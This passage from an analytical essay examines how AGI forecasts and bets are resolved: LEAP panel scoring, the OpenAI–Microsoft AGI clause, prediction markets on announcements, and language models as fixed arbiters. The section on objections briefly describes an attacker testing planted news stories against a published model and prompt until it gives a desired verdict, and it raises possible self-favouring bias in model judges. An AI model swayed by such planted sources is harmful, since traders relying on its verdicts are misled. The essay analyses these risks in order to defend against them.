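The best forecast of the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" also depends on how FRI scores it. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it does not. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, as titotal reports, she should give the average weighted by her probabilities, 36%. If the penalty were the size of the error, she should give the more likely share, 20%. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question. FRI corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

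The AGI question avoids part of this problem because forecasters give the probability that the share will exceed 50%. With shares of 90% and 20%, a majority would choose "rapid" only if progress really was rapid, so the right answer would be the forecaster's own 23%. A majority question works well unless the panel would be almost evenly split, which is quite likely when AI first comes close to the definition. Panelists already disagree about the present. One of the report's authors mentioned that some of them thought AI had already reached the "slow" scenario for 2030, while Bouchard thought even that scenario was extremely ambitious.

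Ezra Karger of FRI and his colleagues defended using the panel's later verdict because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and without a verdict FRI could not measure who had forecast well. Karger also gave the example of Bob, a stubborn expert who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob to predict what his peers will say separates his own view from theirs, and a researcher can reward him if his prediction is right.

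The first argument is good, and titotal accepts that some questions should allow scoring. The argument about Bob is weaker. As titotal points out, a forecast of 50% might come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who thinks the panelists answer at random. titotal suggests first asking people directly how likely each scenario is, and then asking what the panel will say. FRI could do the same for AGI with one extra question, which would show readers how much of the 80% reflects beliefs about AI and how much reflects beliefs about the panel.

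Karger also replied that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings. titotal agreed that the error did not invalidate the rest of the report, but noted that only a handful of its 18 questions were about AI progress in a broad sense.

### When the members change

The panel that decides whether AGI exists will consist mostly of people who did not make the forecasts. If 5% of the members left each year, 29% of today's panel would remain in 2050. The forecasts therefore largely predict the opinions of people FRI has not yet chosen.

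New members could change the verdict even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose that 45% of the panel would call a certain system AGI. If a quarter of the members, with typical opinions, then left and FRI replaced them with people of whom 70% would call it AGI, the overall share would rise to

0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 51%

Old and new members could plausibly differ in this way if, for example, the new ones have worked with advanced AI for their whole careers. Members' professions may matter less, since Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers. But people who make similar forecasts may still apply a definition differently.

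The result also depends on who counts as a panelist, and the announcement of the AGI question uses only the term "LEAP panelists". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the second survey. If all of them could vote, the public would have three quarters of the votes. FRI probably means only the experts, since a question in that survey about the cognitive limitations of AI used the phrase "LEAP expert panelists". Over several decades, the ambiguity could still cause a dispute.

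Panels also lose members without replacing them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) names dropout and long time frames as traditional problems of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and revise their own. LEAP has kept many of its members so far, with 264 experts and superforecasters completing both the first survey and the eighth, about nine months later. The second survey had 335 respondents. Some of the others may have skipped a survey without leaving the panel.

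The panel also has to survive. If it has a 1% chance of closing each year, it has a 79% chance of still existing in 2050. Even if AGI were certain to arrive, with dates spread as in the experts' forecast, this small risk would reduce the chance of a majority verdict to about 77%. The experts gave 80% without assuming that AGI is certain. They must have thought the panel was extremely unlikely to close or, more likely, ignored that risk and treated "LEAP panelists" as shorthand for informed opinion, as the tournament's forecasters seem to have done with Bostrom.

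The median expert surveyed in the spring of 2026 predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, a new result had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Experts who underestimate future progress can still judge a system fairly once they have used it, but one who has publicly predicted AGI for 2060 may be slow to recognise it if it arrives in 2035.

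### What a panel costs

Parallel expected each council member to spend five to nine hours on a quarterly batch of questions, including overheads, or 100 to 180 hours a year for five members. LEAP takes much more time. Its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, so the 277 who answered the second one probably spent about 200 hours on its five questions. Both panels take far more time than the 15 minutes or so that Metaculus normally allows its staff for a question.

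A yes-or-no vote on AGI would take less time than a set of forecasts with written reasons, but it could leave each expert little time to study the evidence. If 339 experts each spent five minutes on the vote, they would use about 28 hours in total. Five people could use the same time to study the evidence for more than five hours each. The large panel is harder for any one member to sway and can keep going after losing dozens of people, while the small one is more likely to notice that a system fails in some occupation. FRI could get some of the benefits of both by paying a few people to write a briefing before everyone votes, much as Parallel planned to do for its council.

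LEAP also has a practical advantage over the council, which existed only to give verdicts. LEAP's members answer surveys anyway, so an occasional vote adds little to the cost. Open Philanthropy and a donor, Craig Falls, fund the panel. It was still running in summer 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes its tenth survey.

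A panel has the least work when it serves only as a reserve. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction market based on a LEAP question, resolves according to a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis or "a similar study selected by an FRI-appointed expert panel". The panel is needed only if the bank does not repeat its study, and then it only has to choose a substitute. This also leaves less room for personal opinion, but it requires a suitable study, so it would not work for a question about whether AGI exists, which no annual study measures.

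## AGI as a contract term between OpenAI and Microsoft

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to let a panel of experts verify whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. A positive verdict would have ended payments worth about a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, far more than the score or small sum of money at stake when a panel settles a forecast. The companies rewrote the agreement six months later, apparently without having used the panel.

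### The board decides

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI planned to pay for its computing by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI. OpenAI's description of its corporate structure gave the board of its non-profit the power to determine when AGI had been achieved.

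The board could work from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much of this wording is open to interpretation. "Most" work could mean more than half of all occupations, hours or wages, and a system that beat people at every desk job might still fall short if physical work counts too. "Outperform" could mean doing the work better, or doing it well enough at a lower price.

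The board was also an interested party, because declaring AGI would free OpenAI from its obligations to Microsoft. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI paying its investors their capped return and carrying on without them, leaving them no legal recourse because they had agreed to it. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for money and computers gave the board reasons to hesitate, but these had as little to do with the state of AI as the reasons for declaring early.

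### A profit figure as a stand-in

In 2023 the companies signed an unpublished agreement with a more concrete condition. AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Information described this condition, in a report that Willison quotes, from documents OpenAI had given to investors.

The $100 billion profit threshold makes sense as a commercial term because it protects Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay it everything it was owed. But the threshold is a poor measure of AI capability. A popular chatbot that made $20 billion a year would reach it in five years without any improvement in its abilities, which would be a false positive. A system that could do almost any job might earn very little if competition from equally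 good systems pushed prices down, which would be a false negative.

The figure also requires more judgment than it seems to, because the reported condition was the *ability* to generate the profits, rather than past profits that an accountant could add up. Someone would have to forecast sales, prices and costs for years ahead, and OpenAI and Microsoft would have had opposing interests in how optimistic that forecast was.

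### The panel of October 2025

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company and needed Microsoft's consent. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a news article about the deal, OpenAI would have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not finished the conversion by the end of the year. Microsoft therefore had leverage to demand a different arbiter. Under the deal that Microsoft (2025) announced, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would verify the declaration.

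Microsoft also reduced what it could lose with a licence to OpenAI's models and products that would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. Several other terms still depended on AGI. The table lists them and what Microsoft (2026) announced about them in April 2026.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | No longer exclusive |
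| Sale of access to OpenAI's models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Until AGI | OpenAI may use any cloud provider |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Computing thresholds for any AGI that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's technology | Until someone declares AGI | Not mentioned |

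The October announcement ties these terms to three different events: AGI itself, a declaration of AGI, and the panel's verification. The contract may have been clearer, but under the terms as announced, if OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had rejected the claim, the thresholds on Microsoft's computing might have ended while the revenue share continued.

Quartz (2026) cites a source who told CNBC that Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was 20%. If OpenAI took in $50 billion in a year, Microsoft would receive $10 billion, so a verdict one year earlier or later could be worth that much. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, but this would have made up for only a small part of the revenue it lost from an earlier verdict.

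### What the companies did not publish

The October announcement contains a single sentence on how the panel would work, as TechRadar noted. It does not cover any of the following:

- who the members are, or how many there would be;
- who appoints and pays them, and whether either company could reject a candidate;
- the definition of AGI they would apply and how sure they would have to be;
- whether they would need a majority or a unanimous vote;
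- how long they could take;
- whether either company could appeal.

The companies do not appear to have published these details later either. Some of the details existed in private, because the companies said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. It is unclear whether that definition was the Charter's, the profit figure or something else. Kurzweil and Kapor published rules for appointing the committee, filling vacancies and settling disagreements for their $20,000 bet, but outsiders could not learn even the basic rules for a decision worth billions.

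Among the missing details, the time limit and the definition of AGI matter especially. Microsoft would have kept its exclusive rights and revenue share while the panel deliberated, so a slow panel would have favoured Microsoft. Experts applying the Charter's definition would have looked at how well AI does people's jobs, but applying the profit figure would have required more knowledge of business than of AI.

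The panel would check a declaration by OpenAI, but the announcement also gave neither Microsoft nor the panel a way to start the process if OpenAI didn't make one. Suppose OpenAI's board had a 30% chance of declaring AGI when it did not exist, and the panel would wrongly approve one in five such declarations. The panel would then reduce the chance of a false declaration taking effect from 30% to 6%. It could do nothing if AGI existed and OpenAI never declared it, and it would sometimes reject correct declarations.

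An outside panel is the best of the three arbiters for determining whether AGI exists, provided that neither company controls its membership. The board had expertise and access to unreleased models, but also a financial interest in the answer. The profit figure left less room for that interest to affect the result, but it measured profit rather than the technology. Outside experts could in principle judge the technology itself, although they would have depended on OpenAI for access to it.

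### How the clause ended

On 27 April 2026, two months after the joint statement, the companies amended their agreement again. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder reported that the clause was gone. According to Quartz, Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI to determine what the companies owe each other.

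This reading is very probably right about the revenue share and the exclusive rights, because neither now depends on AGI. But the April announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, or explain what happened to Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, which the panel's verdict could have ended before 2030. The panel may therefore remain in the contract for that purpose.

Microsoft and OpenAI had more money at stake than any forecaster and could afford to negotiate a detailed definition. They chose dates and a cap instead, which Microsoft presented as more predictable. This suggests that they found AGI a bad basis for a contract, though OpenAI also wanted to renegotiate so that it could sell its models through other cloud providers.

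### Betting on an announcement

Prediction markets on whether OpenAI will announce AGI do not need a definition of AGI. The arbiter only has to check whether the company made the announcement, which requires no testing or knowledge of AI. Under Kalshi's rule, as Solflare reproduces it, OpenAI is the only source for the answer.

The drawback is that OpenAI decides whether and when to use the term "AGI". According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained a few days before GPT-6 Astra launched that nobody had defined AGI well, and he dismissed the word as marketing. A company led by someone with that opinion might build AGI and never announce it, or might announce AGI for the publicity.

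The prices that Solflare lists for Kalshi's contracts fit the idea that traders were forecasting a company's decision. They gave a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. If OpenAI had made no announcement by the end of 2026, the chance that it would make one in 2027 was

(0.26 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 13%

The same calculation for 2028 and 2029 together gives 24%, which is again about 13% a year. If traders had expected AI to cross a clear threshold that OpenAI would have to acknowledge, the yearly chance should probably have risen as AI approached it. A constant rate seems to fit better with traders expecting a decision that the company could make in any year. But prices for distant dates are unreliable, because few people want to lock up their money for so long.

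The AGI clause itself could also affect these markets. While it was in force, a careless statement might have started a dispute with Microsoft, so OpenAI had a reason to avoid the word unless it meant to use its contractual rights. In an invented example, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving before the deadline. Under the clause, OpenAI has a 40% chance of announcing AGI if it arrives and a 2% chance if it does not. Without the clause, those chances rise to 60% and 10%. The chance of a yes resolution then goes from

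0.4 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 9.6%

to

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 20%

The price would double although nothing had changed in AI.

The real prices changed much less. Around the end of 2025, The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance of an announcement during the following year. In early June 2026, with seven months left, ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* showed Polymarket at 12%. A 13% chance spread evenly over the year would have fallen to about 8% by then, so traders apparently thought an announcement in any given month had become more likely. The end of the clause or better models could explain this, but so could chance, since Struct counted only 504 traders and $78,000 in total trades on the Polymarket contract.

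### What OpenAI declared in September 2026

The launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September tested how easy it is to recognise an announcement of AGI. The launch materials contained no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. A few days later, Brockman shared Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived and added a comment (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

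| Statement | Does it speak for OpenAI? | Does it claim that AGI exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI | Doubtful | Yes |
| Brockman to reporters: "Welcome to the AGI era" | Probably | Only by implication |
| Brockman on Huang's claim: "this model, the last one, or the next one" | Doubtful | No, since the next model did not exist yet |
| OpenAI's launch materials | Yes | No |

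No single statement clearly meets both conditions, so a strict arbiter would find that OpenAI had not announced AGI. This seems the better reading. A more lenient arbiter could find that it had, based on Brockman's belief together with his position and the setting, a company press briefing.

Press coverage complicated the decision on Polymarket, whose rules also allow a "consensus of credible reporting" as a source. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, left out the word "personally". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, attributed to the company itself the view that Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI. ClearMarket had noted in June that the Polymarket contract names several sources but has no rule for conflicts between them. Kalshi relies on OpenAI alone, so the same remarks were more likely to produce a yes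 on Polymarket.

After four days of headlines about AGI, the Polymarket contract was apparently still open on 7 September, when Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) promised readers the odds on what OpenAI would announce before 2027. It is unclear how far the price moved or whether anyone formally proposed resolving it as yes.

The argument about Astra concerned issues that these markets do not cover. ARC Prize did not accept Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI because the puzzles are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. Astra scored lower on office work, which is closer to the Charter's definition of AGI. Business Standard lists 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. Without human results on the same tasks, these scores cannot show that Astra outperforms people.

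Huang did not define AGI when he made his claim, which Gary Marcus called "an effort at a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus thought that Astra met only one or two points of his own ten-point definition, which others can dispute because he spelled it out. His complaint about Huang also applies to a market that resolves on an announcement. The market would pay out if OpenAI formally claimed AGI, even if the company gave no definition and Marcus was right that Astra falls short.

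## Language models as arbiters

Polymarket's voters can own shares in the markets they decide, and OpenAI has its own reasons for announcing AGI or keeping quiet about it. A language model has no financial stake in the result, so a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* proposes letting models settle bets, on terms that nobody can change once trading starts. Andrew Hall, who wrote the article, is a political economist at Stanford University and advises start-ups and blockchain protocols. The publisher is part of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in digital assets, so both he and the publisher have an interest in the sector.

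### Fixing the model in advance

Under Hall's proposal, the creator of a market writes resolution criteria as usual and also names an exact version of a model, the prompt it will receive and the sources it may consult. All of this goes on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can secretly edit, so traders can read it before deciding whether to bet. After the deadline, the model runs with that prompt and searches the permitted sources, and its answer determines who gets paid.

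Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute had made part of the case earlier. *My current claims and cruxes on LLM forecasting* (Gooen, 2024) lists resolving questions as one of the jobs language models can do, though not necessarily cheaply or well. Gooen argued that models are easier to study than people because a given version does not change and researchers can rerun it as often as they like. In January 2025, Gooen published another post, *AI for Resolving Forecasting Questions*.

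Models are also cheap and fast. UMA, whose coin owners vote to settle Polymarket's disputes, built a bot that costs about half a cent per question, according to Kota. A vote by the coin owners takes two to four days.

Hall describes several disputes that show the need for better arbiters, but a model would have helped with only some of them. A market on when a US government shutdown would end relied on a government office's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, the website changed on the 13th, and traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. A model that applied the same rule would have given the same answer. The case for a model is stronger in a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, which attracted over $200 million in bets. News outlets described his outfit as a suit, but UMA's voters decided it was not, and critics suspected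 a conflict of interest. UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation.

### How often models agree with people

Several groups have compared models with human arbiters. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that Chainlink Labs, which develops a network that supplies outside data to blockchains, tested GPT-4o on Polymarket questions. Kota used questions from Kalshi. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026), Wen, Zhou and Huang looked only at disputed Polymarket questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues tested a system built by their company, FutureSearch, on AI-written questions.

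| Trial | Arbiter | Questions | Same answer as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainlink Labs | GPT-4o | 1,660 | 89.3% |
| Kota | Best single model | 1,189 | 82.4% |
| Kota | Three models, weighted vote | 1,189 | 83.4% |
| Wen and colleagues | Best of five models | 259, all disputed | 89.6% |
| Wen and colleagues | Worst of five models | 259, all disputed | 71.4% |
| Bosse and colleagues | Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.5 when they disagreed | 100 | 96% |

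By comparison, 98.2% of the answers that people submit to UMA are correct, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. In the Chainlink trial, GPT-4o was 99.7% accurate on sports, but Kota reports that it was only 84.3% accurate on politics. Both figures may overstate its accuracy, because every market in the trial had more than $100,000 in trades, so press coverage was plentiful, and the model may have learned some of the outcomes in training.

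There is also reason for some caution about the 96% figure. From four errors in a sample of 100, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the true error rate is between 1.6% and 9.8%. Their system kept 1,499 of the 14,073 questions it wrote. One condition for keeping a question was that an AI checker rated it "very certainly" resolvable by another AI, and a question about whether AGI exists would have been unlikely to meet that condition.

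The result for disputed questions, which should be the hard cases, may be less impressive than it looks. Wen and colleagues measured agreement with UMA's vote, which can itself be wrong. They also don't report how often the vote was no, so it is unclear how well a model would have done by always answering no. In Kota's trial, that strategy would have been right 59% of the time.

Most of these models are old by now, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but better reasoning cannot make up for missing evidence. Kota's models received ten articles about the hosts of a television show, none of which mentioned the actor Glen Powell. All three models wrongly concluded that he had not hosted it.

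### Objections to a fixed judge

Hall accepts that someone could plant false stories in the sources a model uses. He replies that the prompt should require many independent sources, because fooling several major outlets is hard. This would help, but publishing the model and the prompt also helps the attacker. Unlike with a human arbiter, the attacker could test invented articles on an identical copy until one produced the desired verdict.

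Another objection is that the answer may depend on the wording of the prompt. Bosse and colleagues gave two copies of Gemini 3 Pro the same prompt and a third copy a different one. The two with the same prompt disagreed on 70 of the 1,499 questions (nearly 5%), and each disagreed with the third on about 100 (nearly 7%). So the prompt matters, but the same model can also give different answers to the same prompt, presumably because search results vary and the models' output is partly random. In the trial by Wen and colleagues, Qwen Max gave the same answer three times in a row on 96% of the disputed questions, and GPT-4o on only 64%.

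If a model's judgments vary between runs, the obvious remedy is to run it several times and take the majority, as Wen and colleagues did. In December 2025, Gooen made a related proposal to sample a model's judgments repeatedly to explore and reduce their variation. A contract would then have to specify the number of runs, because otherwise the losing side could ask for another.

Kota's results may contain stronger evidence that prompts matter. In one version of the trial, each model read the other two's reasoning and could revise its answer. Accuracy fell to 76%, which Kota blames on confident but mistaken arguments. However, the debate changed only 88 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two. In total, the three models gave about 220 fewer correct answers than when they worked alone, so nearly all of the loss must have come before they read each other's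 reasoning. The debate version had its own prompts, which may explain the drop.

A model named as arbiter of a bet on AGI by 2030 may also be unavailable by then. OpenAI, for example, withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and Bergen could use it in their longer Turing tests. Recording a commercial model's name on a blockchain does not oblige the company to keep the model available. A model whose files anyone can download would last longer, but if it dates from 2026, it would have to judge the AI of 2030 with the abilities it had in 2026. Gooen expects models' forecasts to get worse as events move away from their training data, and their verdicts may get worse too.

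Hall answers that people would still decide which models to trust and when to update the defaults. This works for new contracts, but replacing the model in a contract people have already bet on would bring back the discretion the proposal is supposed to remove.

A platform that used one model could repeat the same mistake in hundreds of markets. If it used many models, traders would find it harder to compare contracts, and their money would be spread more thinly. Hall suggests experimenting first and then agreeing on a few well-tested combinations of model and prompt.

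Several models could instead vote within each market, but Kota found that this helps surprisingly little. If three models were each right 82% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right with probability

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.91

The actual figure for a simple majority was 82.9%, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

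Hall replies to the general complaint that models make mistakes by saying, "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." Traders can allow for a known quirk, but predictability isn't enough for people who use the price to learn about AI. A model that answered no to every question about AGI would be perfectly predictable, and the price would stay near zero whatever happened.

### Two trials on AI milestones

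Questions about AI seem harder to settle than most. Jacob Pfau, who works on AI alignment at the UK's AI Security Institute, guesses that fewer than 5% of Polymarket's markets are contentious but calls the AI questions on Manifold and Metaculus "a lot worse".

Manifold has a market called "AI Singularity" that an AI manages. Users can type commands to suggest a new option, ask what an option means or request a check of whether it has come true. Anyone who requests a check in bad faith is blocked for a week. This is almost the opposite of Hall's proposal, because the description doesn't identify the model or include its prompt, and the AI can rewrite an option's criteria after adding it.

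When a user asked what counts as announcing AGI, the AI wrote definitions for four companies. It only has to check whether a company has made an official claim, not recognise AGI itself, but the definitions still contain mistakes. For Anthropic, the AI mentioned high levels on the company's "Autonomous Scaling Levels" (ASL). ASL stands for AI Safety Levels, which are standards for safeguards and not a definition of AGI.

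The AI also rewrote an option about a treaty to restrict AI research. Under the new criteria, an agreement between any two of eight major powers counts, but the new title requires the United States and China. A treaty between Britain and France would satisfy the criteria but not the title. Manifold's moderators decide ambiguous cases under the criteria, so people might still have to resolve this option.

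Models had a smaller role in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). In January its author made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In August the author scored them with help from two models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, but made the final decisions.

Fable was more inclined than Sol to judge that a prediction had come true. One prediction was that AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Fable answered that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, while Sol answered that it probably had not happened. The author leaned towards Sol's answer and called the result unclear. Fable also accepted at first that AI could make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph of instructions. When the author asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

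Both models answered that AI could probably already make a decent visual novel (a simple story game) from a one-paragraph prompt, and cited games advertised as almost entirely made by AI. The author suspected that most of those games had taken more human work than writing a single paragraph, but thought a good set-up could probably meet the strict criteria.

People caught an ambiguity in another prediction, that AI would write a paper fit for a top mathematics journal. The author had counted this as achieved because AI systems had solved more than a dozen open problems. Several readers replied that the systems could not explain their results well enough to write such a paper. The author settled on "beaten in spirit", a verdict that an arbiter bound by the exact wording could not give.

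The post also shows how easily the conditions of a judgment can change. Because of a payment problem, Sol ran on its fastest setting for part of the conversation and on a more thorough one for the rest. A contract like the one Hall proposes would also have to specify that setting.

### Asking a model whether AGI exists

The trials could measure accuracy because each question had an accepted answer, but a question about AGI may have none. If the prompt includes a definition, the model must still interpret phrases such as OpenAI's "most economically valuable work". Without a definition, the verdict will depend largely on how people used "AGI" in the model's training text.

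A fixed model's age is an advantage here, because its standard should not rise as people get used to better AI, whereas Ramana Kumar's may change before he decides Kokotajlo's bet. Traders could also learn the model's standard beforehand by describing hundreds of imaginary systems to it, more than any human arbiter would agree to judge. They would need to vary the wording to check whether the verdicts were stable.

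Such tests might reveal a habit that Kota found. One question was whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. All three models saw estimates totalling about $825 billion, but they answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law, although it had. A model with this habit might answer that AGI does not exist until a source plainly says it does. That source would most likely be a company's announcement, so the answer would depend on what companies say. Gemini 3 Pro had the opposite weakness in the trial by Bosse and colleagues. It tended to accept search snippets at face value, and in September 2026 it might have accepted a headline saying that AGI had arrived.

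A model might also favour systems from its own developer. An OpenAI model judging OpenAI's newest system, for example, might have been trained to speak well of the company's products, or to be modest about them. The copies of Claude that trade on Manifold said they were not AGI, so the bias could go either way. None of the trials measured this bias. One test would be to swap the developers' names in the evidence, although the judge might still recognise a system from its test scores. Fable's role in *Hurtling through 2026* raises the same concern, because part of the evidence for one prediction was that Fable itself had beaten a Pokémon game.

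Using models from several developers as judges could offset each model's bias toward its own developer, but the models might still share other biases. Kota suggests letting three models settle a question only when they all agree with high confidence, and leaving the rest to people. The models were right on 97.9% of such questions, which made up 47% of the total. Agreement without high confidence was much less reliable. A simple majority vote produced 203 mistakes, and all three models agreed on the wrong answer in 114 of them.

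Models are also poor at predicting, before trading starts, which markets will be disputed. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which later led to a dispute, and the best model predicted correctly whether a market would be disputed only 57% of the time. Markets on AGI don't need such a warning, because disputes about AGI are already expected. While AI systems are near the borderline, models from different developers would probably disagree about whether they qualify or lack confidence, and under Kota's rule people would then decide.

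## Fixed criteria and discretion compared

All the arrangements so far, from named judges to language models, combine terms written in advance with some judgment at the end. The table compares them, and its last column gives the error that seems more likely, judged against what the people who set up the forecast wanted to know. If a question asks for a date, a date that is much too late counts as a false no.

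| Case | Who decides | Fixed beforehand | Left to judgment | If the arbiter is gone | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Committee of three; Long Now Foundation if the bettors disagree | Length of interviews, votes needed per trial | Choice of test judges, how to combine trials | The foundation fills vacancies | False no: an honest machine fails |
| Metaculus weak-AGI list | Metaculus staff; the author and two experts in a dispute | Four tests for one system | "Reliably", "unified", equivalent tests | Metaculus can decide | False no: nobody runs the Atari test |
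| RemNi's 2027 market | Reeves's market, then moderators for a yes | A general description | What the description means | Moderators have already taken over | False no: a yes needs two decisions |
| Reeves's market | Daniel Reeves | Conditions on cost and speed | Whether bosses would prefer the AI | Moderators may take over | False no: he has long bet against early AGI |
| Manifold's yearly poll | Users who vote | More than half must say yes | The meaning of "AGI" | Another user can hold the poll | False yes: one chance majority is enough |
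| Kokotajlo's bet | Ramana Kumar | Date and a starting list | The list itself | The bettors renegotiate | False no: his standard may rise |
| Math Olympiad market | Yudkowsky or Christiano | Contest and medal | Whether the attempt was fair | The other can confirm | False yes: one acknowledgment is enough |
| Alexander's image bet | The bettors, then Gwern | Five prompts, ten images each | Whether a picture fits | No known successor | False yes: ten attempts per prompt |
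| Bostrom question | Nick Bostrom | Three dates | His idea of AGI | No known successor | False no: he may die first |
| LEAP question | Majority of the panel | Levels of skill and cost | Whether a system meets them in every occupation | FRI recruits new members | False no: the panel closes or is slow to agree |
| OpenAI–Microsoft panel | Unnamed experts | Unpublished definition | Unknown | Unknown | False no: OpenAI never declares AGI |
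| Kalshi contract on OpenAI | Kalshi staff | OpenAI as the only source | Whether a remark is an announcement | Other staff | False yes: OpenAI uses the word for publicity |
| "AI Singularity" market | A language model | Little | Criteria it can rewrite | Moderators | Either |

False noes are more common in the table because a yes usually requires both a capable machine and someone to run a test, make a declaration or win over a majority. If nobody does, the answer stays no. The arrangements that lean towards a false yes need only one such act. Some bettors may accept the risk of a false no to get a yes that nobody can doubt. A trader on Manifold considers that kind of yes the purpose of the Turing test.

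### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face a similar choice. A law can set a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, or forbid driving at an excessive speed and let a court decide what was excessive. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the ban on excessive speed a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the difference as one of timing, with lawmakers working out what a rule requires before people act and a court working out what a standard requires afterwards.

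A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work to apply, both for courts and for people trying to predict a court's decision. Lawmakers write a law once, but courts may apply it thousands of times, so rules suit common situations and standards suit rare ones. If a rule takes W more hours to write than a standard and saves A hours at each use, it saves time overall if it is used more than W / A times.

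A forecast about AGI normally gets a single verdict. Suppose a detailed list of tests takes 100 hours longer to write than "AGI exists if Kumar says so" and saves the arbiter 50 hours per verdict. The list would save time overall only if it were used for more than two verdicts, so letting Kumar decide would take less time for a single forecast.

But this leaves out the forecasters, who, like Kaplow's drivers, have to work out beforehand how someone will decide. If guessing an arbiter's standard takes each of them 15 minutes longer than reading a list, 200 forecasters are enough to make up the other 50 hours. About 1,700 people have forecast on Metaculus's weak-AGI question, whereas Kokotajlo's bet has two parties. If time is the only consideration, a list makes sense for a public question and a trusted person makes sense for a private bet.

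Fixed criteria can still be expensive to apply, however. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules took effort to write, and one session under them needs at least 72 hours of the judges' time and 54 hours of the foils'. Kevin Kelly, who is involved with Long Bets, explains in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that the site keeps part of the growth in the stakes to pay for deciding bets later. If the $20,000 grew by 5% a year and the foundation took half of each year's growth, it would collect about $19,000 over the bet's 27 years. That would cover a session with amateurs at $50 an hour ($6,300), but experts at $150 an hour would use up nearly all of it, leaving little for recruitment or equipment.

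Rules written decades in advance also rest on worse information. When Kurzweil excluded computer-enhanced judges in 2002, for example, he could not allow for chatbots. A court that applies a standard can take such changes into account without extra work.

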